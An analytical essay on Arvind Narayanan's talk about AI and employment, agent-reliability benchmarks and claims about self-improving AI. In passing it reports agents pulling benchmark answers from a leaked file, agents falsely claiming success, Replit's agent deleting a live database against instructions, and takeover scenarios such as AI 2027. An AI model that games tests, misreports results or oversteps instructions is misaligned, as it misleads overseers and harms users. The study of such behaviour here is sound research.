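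Slower hiring mostly hurts people who don't yet have a job. In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Total employment in a profession can therefore look healthy even as it becomes harder to enter. One reader of the June essay argued that junior software engineers learn by doing the execution work that agents now take over, so in five years there may be too few seniors to decide and deliver. Yet He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers in how much AI raised their output, which gives firms no obvious reason to stop hiring juniors.

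Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT appeared, freelancers on the platform Upwork whose work it could do got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Those figures reflect the models of early 2023. The finding fits the sandwich well, because freelancers mostly sell the middle layer. Someone who hires a freelancer to edit a text has already decided what they want and usually takes charge of the result.

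### When cheaper work creates more jobs

Narayanan expects demand for software engineers to hold up because cheaper software will lead people to want much more of it. In the talk he called this idea both Jevons's paradox and the lump-of-labour fallacy, as if the two were nearly the same. They are different claims, because the lump-of-labour fallacy concerns the total amount of work in the economy rather than the work in a particular occupation.

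The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work in the whole economy. The amount isn't fixed, because automation lowers prices or raises profits, and people spend what they save or earn on other things, which somebody has to make. But the new work may be in nursing or construction, so software engineers can't conclude that there will still be jobs in software.

Jevons's paradox concerns the use of a single resource. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power had so many new uses. The same can happen with labour, but only if demand rises enough when prices fall.

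Suppose AI makes engineers g times as productive and the price of software falls by the same factor. If demand has a constant price elasticity ε, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about ε%, sales grow by a factor of g^ε. Dividing by the productivity gain g, the number of engineers changes by a factor of g^(ε − 1), so employment rises only if ε is greater than 1. With the 1.43-fold gain from Amdahl's law, an elasticity of 1.5 means about 20% more engineers, and an elasticity of 0.5 means about 16% fewer. This assumes that engineers' time is the only cost and that companies pass on all of the saving. If they keep part of it as profit, prices fall less and demand grows less.

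Narayanan and Kapoor say that demand for software is highly price elastic, but they do not estimate the elasticity. They cite the long growth in programming jobs and the amount of code in a modern car, about a hundred million lines. They contrast this with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can only eat so much. A developer who commented on the essay described how demand can grow without anyone noticing. Colleagues had begun to say that the company's product search had got worse. It worked as well as ever, but they now expected it to understand what they meant.

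The evidence from app marketplaces is less encouraging. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while businesses still have many processes they could turn into software. That is plausible, and it means their forecast should be tested mainly on business software. Good data on business software are scarce, partly because companies build so much of it for themselves.

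### Radiologists, translators and lawyers

Narayanan used three other professions to argue that the pattern extends beyond software. One was radiology. A decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Narayanan said their numbers have grown while they enthusiastically adopted AI, partly because faster and cheaper scans are in greater demand, but he gave no figures. An ageing population would need more scans even without AI, so the growth shows that Hinton was wrong about the timing but doesn't show how much AI contributed.

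Narayanan said that employment for translators has stayed roughly stable, and that forecasters expect this to continue, even though AI was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. The official projections he seems to have had in mind do look stable. Slator, which covers the translation industry, reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of interpreters and translators to rise about 2%, from 78,300 in 2023 to 80,100 in 2033. But that count combines two rather different jobs, and some of the reasons the Bureau gave for growth, such as military and security needs and sign-language interpreting by video, have little to do with translating documents. A fall in written translation, or in what translators can charge, might not show up in the total.

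Narayanan argued that AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, which means more work for lawyers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of lawyers to grow by 5.2% by 2033, about the average for all occupations, and the number of paralegals and legal assistants to grow by 1.2%. It said AI could reduce the time both groups spend reviewing documents.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since replaced both sets of projections, and its forecasts for these jobs may have changed. According to a Bureau fact sheet, most of the changes it makes to its projections to account for AI are in a few fields, including legal services and the media and arts group, which includes translators. It would be risky to rely heavily on a forecast of stability in either field.

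### Narrow jobs and wide ones

Narayanan does expect some jobs to shrink. More than 20 years ago, the Bureau began to count programmers separately from software engineers. Programmers mainly write code to someone else's specification, while engineers also help decide what to build and answer for the result. The number of programmers has since fallen, and Narayanan and Kapoor say programmers earn much less than engineers. Narayanan predicts the same split in more and more fields, with narrow technical jobs declining while jobs that need judgment and knowledge of the customer's business grow. The projections for lawyers and paralegals show a mild version of this split.

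Some of the shift between programmers and engineers may only reflect employers giving grander titles to people who did much the same work. Wide jobs may also grow without employers promoting programmers into them, if people who already make the decisions can now write the code themselves. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest proportional gain from AI, about 86%, which the researchers think reflects managers who had written little code before. Narayanan and Kapoor bet against a related possibility, that lawyers will build legal software without engineers. They argue that the hard part has always been judgment, and that people made similar predictions about the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL.

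In his July interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, which Kling excerpts, Narayanan took the prediction further. He said that jobs will come to consist of what economists sometimes call "interstitial tasks", the work left over once AI does everything that people can specify precisely. This prediction covers all jobs in the long run, whereas the sandwich described how engineers divide their time today. It is a large concession, because much of what now counts as deciding or delivering could also become specifiable, and AI would then do it. Narayanan and Kapoor address this in the June essay, arguing that once AI can make a decision, that decision no longer gives a firm an advantage over its rivals, so people move on to harder ones.

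He also repeated to Mounk the argument that value moves to whatever people have not automated, saying that anyone can copy work that AI can do. One of Kling's readers doubted this, because AI's answers seemed so closely fitted to the reader's own questions that they hardly felt like copies. A bigger problem is that scarce human labour may still pay badly if buyers don't want what people can offer. Narayanan said that 95% of jobs in rich societies already exist because people need something to do, and that this could rise to 99% or more. He may be right, but someone must be willing to pay for those jobs.

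The researcher Molly Kinder is more worried than Narayanan about the next few years. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she argues that people who could do their work alone in a closet, with only a computer, will probably be in trouble eventually. Her test is whether a job requires someone to be physically present, while Narayanan's is whether anyone can write down what the job requires. Both tests suggest that a copy editor is at risk and a nurse is not, but only Kinder's suggests that a software architect who works from home is at risk. For now, the employment figures support Narayanan's view.

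## What tests of agent reliability show

Narayanan also attributes AI's slow effect on jobs to the unreliability of agents. He pointed out that people in many occupations use AI for far less than they could. Slow adoption explains part of this gap, but he suggested that people who have tried AI at work without much success may also know something about its limits that the AI industry doesn't. His Princeton group therefore measured reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves, separately from its average success rate. According to the transcript in AI as Normal Technology, accuracy rose sharply over about 24 months of model releases, while reliability rose by only "five or ten percentage points".

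### What users worry about

Narayanan said that reliability is the concern people cite most. The best evidence is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of the company's users in 159 countries in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. At some point in the interview, 37% described unreliability as a harm, and about four in five of those had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of all the lawyers interviewed had experienced it themselves.

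The sample leaves out people who gave up on AI because it made too many mistakes, so it may understate the problem. But Anthropic's category covers false statements, invented citations and the time people lose to checking. Those complaints are largely about accuracy, or how often AI is wrong. So although the survey shows that errors bother users a great deal, it can't show that unpredictable errors bother them more than frequent ones.

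### How the researchers tested agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Narayanan is a co-author of the paper, which also appeared at ICML 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. They took 165 questions from GAIA, and an agent answers these by browsing the web, running code and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds, and it succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

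Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions by having a language model reword each task in five ways, imitating real users' typos and abbreviations. They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls, and changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

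They calculated twelve metrics from these runs, in four groups drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same outcome by similar steps and at similar cost. Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy an agent keeps despite rewording, faults and new formats. Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. Safety, which they define narrowly, covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows.

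### Two agents that are 70% accurate

Narayanan explained consistency using the example of an agent that is 70% accurate. It might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. He said that none of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguishes between these cases.

The study's measure of outcome consistency does. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p is one half. Consistency on that task is 1 minus the variance as a share of this maximum:

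1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

The agent's score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is its chance of solving a given task. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, because p is either 1 or 0 on every task. An agent that solves every task 70% of the time scores (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16, and it succeeds on five runs of a task in a row only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and leave the rest to people, but someone would have to check all of the second agent's work.

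The 0.16 figure is accurate only with enough runs to estimate p well. With K runs, the expected score is higher by 4p(1 − p)/K, because a few runs can easily agree by luck. With the study's five runs, the second agent would score about 0.33 on average instead of 0.16, and an agent that succeeded half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The published scores are therefore somewhat too high for erratic agents.

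An agent that fails a task every time also counts as perfectly consistent. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, the least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another agent solved 66.5% and scored 0.69. If successive models go from never solving a task to solving it half the time and then always, their consistency on it falls from 1 to 0, then returns to 1. The formula therefore accounts for some of the lack of progress in consistency, because it gives lower scores to agents that are partway through learning to do the tasks.

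### Better calibrated, hardly more consistent

The four groups of metrics changed at very different rates. Newer models broke rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate, also improved, and Claude models did best on it. On τ-bench, however, agents were still badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed even modest improvement.

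Agents made less progress at telling their successes from their failures. Suppose an agent reviews code, says it is 70% sure of every verdict and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which verdicts to check. Rabanser and colleagues measure this ability, which they call discrimination, as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The tracker's scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, and its most accurate agent, which solved 80% of tasks, scored 0.54. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse.

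Consistency hardly improved either. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and so varies more from run to run.

Most agents handled server errors well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. An agent in τ-bench can take only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often does no harm, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the mistake grows in later steps.

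The same difference may explain why overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The researchers call GAIA's tasks open-ended because agents browse the web to solve them, but each task has one short correct answer, which makes it verifiable in the talk's terms. These results may therefore understate the trouble agents have with truly open-ended work.

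### What the overall score hides

The "five or ten percentage points" refers to an overall score, the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. They acknowledge that choosing and weighting the metrics is subjective, and the tracker's highest- and lowest-ranked agents show how much those choices matter.

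| Agent on the tracker | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Lowest-ranked | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

An agent that fails at five tasks in six still scores 0.69, so the score has much less room to rise than accuracy does. Robustness has almost no room to rise, because it compares each agent with its own normal performance. Predictability accounts for about 14 of the 18 points between the two agents. Comparing a rise of five or ten points on this scale with the rise in accuracy makes progress look slower than it was for some purposes. Agents have improved a lot for a company that mainly needs accurate confidence ratings, but little for one that needs the same result every time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes using these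 metrics to test agents in finance, keeping them separate and setting a minimum for each before testing starts.

The study's numbers have also changed since it first appeared in February 2026. The original consistency formula mistakenly gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed, when four successes out of five should have scored 0.36. Outside readers spotted the error and the researchers corrected it. The researchers also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA questions from a file left in the agents' working folder or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and they blocked access to both. They report that the general trend held after both fixes and the addition of newer models.

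Two benchmarks are a narrow base for a claim about agents in general, and τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how consistent a ranking of models would be if someone repeated the evaluation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the estimate was about 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for nine benchmarks that together had the same number of tasks.

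The researchers also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and scaffolds can matter as much as models. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 reproduced 94.9% of the papers in a corrected version of CORE-Bench when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool, but 51.3% when it ran in the benchmark's own scaffold. A company that uses a better scaffold than the Princeton group may get a more reliable agent from the same model.

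### Whether high accuracy would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be certain of every answer, but they say that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. Until agents reach it, two that are equally accurate can fail in very different ways, and one that does well on a benchmark may do badly when conditions change slightly.

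The objection is stronger than they acknowledge, at least for consistency. Under their own formula, an agent with average accuracy a has a consistency score of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Nadgir and colleagues, who include Narayanan, found some support for this when they ran five OpenAI models repeatedly on CORE-Bench. The most accurate model was also the most consistent. But the agents succeeded on 93% of runs while reporting an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence ratings distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance.

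In their February post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think an agent working alone where mistakes are serious would have to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate for reliability to stop mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. At 99.9%, an agent that handled 10,000 refunds a day would still get about ten wrong.

That is a higher standard than most employees meet. People typically score a little over 90% on GAIA, according to the reliability study. Companies tolerate human error because they can train or dismiss the person responsible, and because different employees tend to make different mistakes. A flaw in one model, by contrast, can affect every customer at once. Those are good reasons to hold agents to a higher standard than people, but how much higher depends on the job. A company may accept an agent that makes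 somewhat more mistakes if it costs far less and the mistakes are easy to fix.

According to the same post, reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The study has too few models near the top of the scale to test that expectation.

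### Models released since the study

The newest models in the tracker date from April and May 2026, so its scores can't show whether later models have closed the gap. Tests from the autumn use other methods, and their results on this question are mixed.

The most encouraging results come from *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026). They wrote 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. They asked 18 models each question six times, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each variant in a group four times.

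| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 attempts at a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

For both companies, the newer model's score in the last column is about half as far from 100% as the older model's. GPT-6.2 Astra also closely resembles the first of Narayanan's two agents. It answers nearly every question correctly in either all four attempts or none, so its few failures are mostly the same from run to run.

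However, these were single questions answered without tools, and an agent has many more chances to go wrong. Earlier models had failed these questions, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right even though Kelly and colleagues had already removed those that fewer than three of the four testers could answer.

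Agents still vary more from run to run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results changed between runs on 18% of 50 repeated tasks for a GPT model and on 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. These figures are only roughly comparable because the models had different mixes of earlier successes and failures on the tasks. Average scores barely changed, since tasks that went from pass to fail offset those that went from fail to pass.

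Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested robustness under harsher conditions than the Princeton group used. They gave 16 models 618 tasks in simulated apps for things like email and payments, and planted up to four hazards. In one example, a user asks the agent to set a particular password, and the agent finds an email from the user's friend proposing a different one. Another hazard is an error message that leaves it unclear whether a payment went through, so trying again might pay twice.

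With all the hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Lia and Dipta stress that the strongest models lost the most, but this is true only in percentage points. Fable 5.1 kept 58% of its normal success rate, compared with 45% for the average, so it was more robust than average by the Princeton group's definition. The share of runs in which agents claimed success they hadn't achieved rose from 27% to 61%.

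The gap has therefore narrowed considerably on short, simple questions, but it remains wide for agents when other people interfere or tools fail in confusing ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents handled faults almost perfectly, but suspected that their tests were too easy. Lia and Dipta's results support that suspicion.

### Agents that work alone and agents that help

Narayanan's main practical conclusion was that companies should build two different kinds of agent. An automation agent acts without anyone checking its work first, so it needs to behave the same way each time. A collaboration agent helps someone who reviews its output, and for creative work that person may want it to be unpredictable. A writing assistant, for example, would be useless if it produced the same story every time. Narayanan complained that the industry treats an automation agent as a collaboration agent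 with the user removed. He thinks the two need different scaffolds and perhaps different training.

He also proposed that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and being automated. A lawyer can use a general-purpose agent on an important contract by checking everything it writes, but then the work isn't automated. Someone can let the same agent sort holiday photographs unsupervised, because little depends on the result. A bank can automate large payments with software built only for that purpose.

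Trying to have all three has sometimes harmed companies. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. An agent from the programming company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

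These cases illustrate the rule but don't establish it. The study doesn't establish it either, because it sets no reliability threshold for high-stakes work. "High-stakes" is also so vague that if a general-purpose agent did well on its own, one could always say the stakes had been low. That would be hard to say of the company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed less of the code without having to reverse more of it, because a business depends on that software.

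Narayanan gave the rule as one reason AI remains, for now, more a tool for collaboration than a technology that "automates workers away". The rule explains why companies still need people to check agents' work, but it is little help in estimating how many. If agents become reliable enough for one person to supervise the work that five people used to do, that person will still be collaborating with AI, but the other four may need other jobs.

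## Why the talk says no laboratory milestone will end human work

After discussing jobs and reliability, Narayanan turned to AI that can improve itself, which might make all of that evidence irrelevant. He asked the audience to suppose that a company built such a system within a year. He said the usual view in the AI community is that self-improvement would lead almost automatically to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then to superintelligence, a view he called "a little bit silly".

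### Four different goals

Narayanan objects that this view combines four goals, and that reaching one does not bring any of the others. Recursive self-improvement is the automation of AI research itself. Humanlike AI would match people across a range of mental abilities. Economically transformative AI would do enough valuable work to change the whole economy. Superintelligence would far exceed human performance at most tasks. The term "AGI" blurs these goals because some people define it by humanlike thinking and others by valuable work. In the AI as Normal Technology transcript, Narayanan compares AI researchers to explorers sailing to Hawaii. One name for all the islands is enough while the explorers are far away, but as they get close they need a name for each island.

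Narayanan said that Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, had made similar points. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) separated three disagreements: how far the current way of building models can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether AI systems will remain tools. Google's use of its Gemini model to speed up model training by 1% was a case of AI improving AI. It saved millions of dollars, but nobody would expect a 1% gain to produce superintelligence. Toner thought that bugs, poor research judgment and physical constraints might slow further gains.

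The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks forecasters wrongly assume that capabilities arrive together. But in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he is more worried about AI self-improvement than Narayanan, who said in the talk that he was not very worried about it. Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in ability that feeds on itself, though he finds the idea credible. Even without an explosion, he thinks the possible speed-up makes self-improvement one of the biggest issues in AI.

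### What a company might mean by self-improvement

A company could say that its AI had built its own successor and mean only that software had tested a model's suggestions and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search". Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how much a model changes after each batch of examples, and programs have searched for good ones for years. At the other extreme, the claim could mean that an AI system had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas improve AI, most of whom do not work for the company.

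The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects something in between. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be better than any person at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips together. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would then become more valuable relative to skill at carrying them out.

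Narayanan similarly thinks that self-improvement in the near future could greatly increase speed and efficiency but would do much less for qualities that a machine cannot measure, such as creativity. Greater efficiency could still have large economic effects. If a model cost a tenth as much to run, a company could have it attempt each task ten times for the same money, or use it for work that had been too cheap to be worth automating.

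The claim that no goal implies another is also much weaker if "self-improvement" means replacing the whole research community. Automated search clearly doesn't imply humanlike AI, but a system that could replace the community would need to be as creative as the best people in a very demanding field, which is a large part of what Narayanan means by humanlike AI. He did say that AI is a long way from this and named creativity as one of many barriers, so he has a reply. But that reply is a forecast about what AI will be able to do, and if it is wrong, his case depends on obstacles outside the laboratory.

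### Decades of work without better models

In one sense, Narayanan agrees with people who say AGI is already here. He thinks existing models are good enough to transform the economy once people deal with the obstacles to using them, which might take a couple of decades. This follows from his first argument. If the obstacles lie outside the models, better models will not remove them quickly, and people will gradually remove them even if the models stay the same.

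Narayanan listed four obstacles, none of which he said would be solved in the lab or by "the next model release on Tuesday". AI has to be reliable, and it has to work with the systems that organisations already use. Professions such as law and medicine depend on tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, and someone has to make it available to the models. Regulation also often forbids useful applications outright, sometimes for good reasons.

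That is too strong for reliability, which depends partly on the model, as GPT-6.2 Astra's gains on Google's easy questions suggest. Better coding agents could also write much of the software that connects AI to existing systems. To capture tacit knowledge, the blogger theahura (2026) proposes in *AI is not a normal technology* that people be paid to record themselves at work and that the recordings be added to the next training run. This could capture a lot, but a recording of what a surgeon does may not show why, and many professionals may refuse to take part. Regulation is the best example of an outside obstacle, because no company can approve its own model for use in hospitals. Better models could still make the process shorter than the decades Narayanan expects.

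He rejects the idea of a race to AGI for the same reason. Some strategists compare it to the Manhattan Project and expect the economic rewards to go to the country that reaches a certain capability first. Narayanan says no such milestone exists, because the economic potential is already there and countries will realise it by adopting AI. This is a reasonable argument against racing for economic reasons, but it is weaker against governments that fear a rival's military or hacking abilities, because armed forces may adopt AI faster than he expects hospitals and offices to. The AI Futures Project counts the military among the most important early adopters, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in summer 2025.

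### Clinical trials and the weather

Narayanan said the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. He was responding to the common expectation that a superintelligence will cure cancer. Even if a computer designs a promising molecule in a day, doctors still have to wait to see what it does to patients.

Suppose the laboratory work on a drug takes five years and the trials take ten. If AI did the laboratory work instantly, the drug would arrive after ten years instead of fifteen, which is 1.5 times as fast. But this calculation follows a single drug. If AI also made each candidate twice as likely to succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many successful drugs. Slow trials delay the first benefits by years, but they don't prevent a large increase in the number of cures after that.

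Economists make a more general version of this argument. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argue that bottlenecks can slow the production of ideas too. Automating most tasks therefore has a very different effect from automating all of them. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work instantly, the whole job gets done 10 times as fast, and if it does 99%, 100 times as fast, with no limit only at 100%. Narayanan's opponents think AI will automate all the tasks or find a way around those that remain.

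Some limits would hold for any intelligence. Narayanan's example was predicting the exact weather a year ahead. Chaos makes this practically impossible because tiny errors in today's measurements keep growing. If errors doubled every two days, measurements twice as accurate would extend a forecast by only two days, and forecasting a year ahead would need measurements more than 10⁵⁰ times as accurate. He said a surprising number of tasks are like this and people are already close to the limit on them, but he named no others.

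Neither example shows that people will keep their jobs. If people and AI can forecast about equally far ahead, a weather service can choose whichever costs less. A ten-year trial would still take ten years if AI designed it, found the patients and analysed the results, but it might employ far fewer people. These limits are good evidence against sudden cures for every disease. To argue against sudden job losses, Narayanan has to rely more on the obstacles to adoption and on his belief that people working with AI can stay ahead of AI working alone.

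### The case that AI could remove the bottlenecks

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes it as one in which AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, explains in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor how this could happen despite slow institutions.

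The process starts inside the AI companies, which face little regulation, are skilled at using AI, and can use each new model immediately. The models speed up AI research, which produces better models, until the companies have superintelligence. They then use it to overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In summer 2025, the AI Futures Project expected this loop to begin within two to ten years. If the project is right, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not delay the early steps, and the systems that eventually dealt with those institutions would be far more capable than any that Narayanan's evidence covers.

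Narayanan and Kapoor had written that automation of AI research would increase gradually, with no single moment when companies achieve self-improvement. The AI Futures Project agrees, but expects the growth to be extremely steep. It compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". This is a problem for the way Narayanan framed his second argument. He told researchers that no milestone would *suddenly* put them all out of work, but that would be little comfort to someone who lost a career over three years.

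The project also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious organisations, when the boldest users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided on it. The study shows that workers can sometimes get around an institution that seems to stand in the way, but asking a chatbot to check a treatment plan is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital, so it doesn't refute the claim that adaptation is slow. The project also doesn't accept the decades spent on self-driving cars as evidence that progress has a speed limit. Because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, it attributes the delay to the amount of data AI needs, which it expects to fall.

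Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and policymakers that "the singularity is here" in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He meant that AI has begun to accelerate science and technology so much that people will struggle to keep up. He argued that countries have employed more and more researchers for half a century and got less from each of them. AI can now do some of that research itself.

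Clark's examples outside software included proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. The last is the most relevant to Narayanan's argument, because robots that run experiments could remove a bottleneck outside the computer. Clark also mentioned drugs designed largely by AI that are now in trials, the stage Narayanan says takes 10 to 15 years. Science could speed up overall while particular fields still face long delays. Clark acknowledged that he is helping to bring about the events he describes, and his company would benefit if governments and businesses believed him.

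Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that he sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He also thinks people might have very little chance of competing with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need years of cautious use in the world before it can do the most consequential work. If Christiano is right, a company could skip much of that real-world use.

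### An argument that new jobs would not help

According to theahura, the only real disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, but better. The argument has three premises: there is some number of jobs, AI will end up doing any job it does better than a person, and AI can do everything better than a person. If all three hold, AI will take every existing job and any new jobs it creates.

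The logic is sound, but Narayanan would reject the second premise as well as the third. A hospital may have to employ a licensed doctor even if an AI system makes better diagnoses, and a client may want a lawyer who can be sued. As long as computing power is scarce, companies will use it where it earns the most, which may leave other work to people even if AI could do it better. That work might not pay well, because employers could switch to AI once it became cheap enough.

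The argument also includes no estimate of how long AI would take to learn each new kind of job, and people could still build careers if it took decades. The three premises are therefore compatible with the slow transition that Narayanan predicts, but they count against his hope that people will always find something else to do.

### Logic and likelihood

Narayanan shows that self-improvement doesn't logically imply superintelligence. One possible counterexample is enough, such as an automated search that makes a model 1% faster to train. Just as clearly, a superintelligence that nobody was allowed to use would not transform the economy.

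But a researcher planning a career needs to know what would happen in practice. Heavy rain doesn't logically imply a flood either, and people who live beside a river still have reason to worry about it. Let A be the event that self-improvement soon produces AI that is better than people at nearly all work, and let B be the event that employers then adopt it within a few years. The probability of both is

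P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Narayanan shows that neither factor has to be 100%. He gives no number for either, but if each were 50%, their product would be 25%, which is a large risk to someone's livelihood.

Others have estimated something close to the first factor. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, leading to AI more competent than any human expert, at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, puts it at around 20%, but still gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. These are personal judgements, and neither is a forecast of mass unemployment, but Narayanan's "no world" implies that even a 20% chance doesn't matter.

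People can also share much of Narayanan's scepticism about today's models and still expect superintelligence soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose remark about AI's lack of creativity Narayanan used on a slide, has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their usefulness at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it is naive to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

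Narayanan has some practical evidence that the second factor is low, including the slow electrification of factories and the obstacles companies already meet. Kokotajlo's record adds a little more. In 2021 he published predictions for the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about technology "eerily accurate", but say the ones about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. This supports their view that better AI doesn't determine what happens to society. It also gives a reason to doubt anyone's forecast of social change, including the forecast that adaptation will take a couple of decades.

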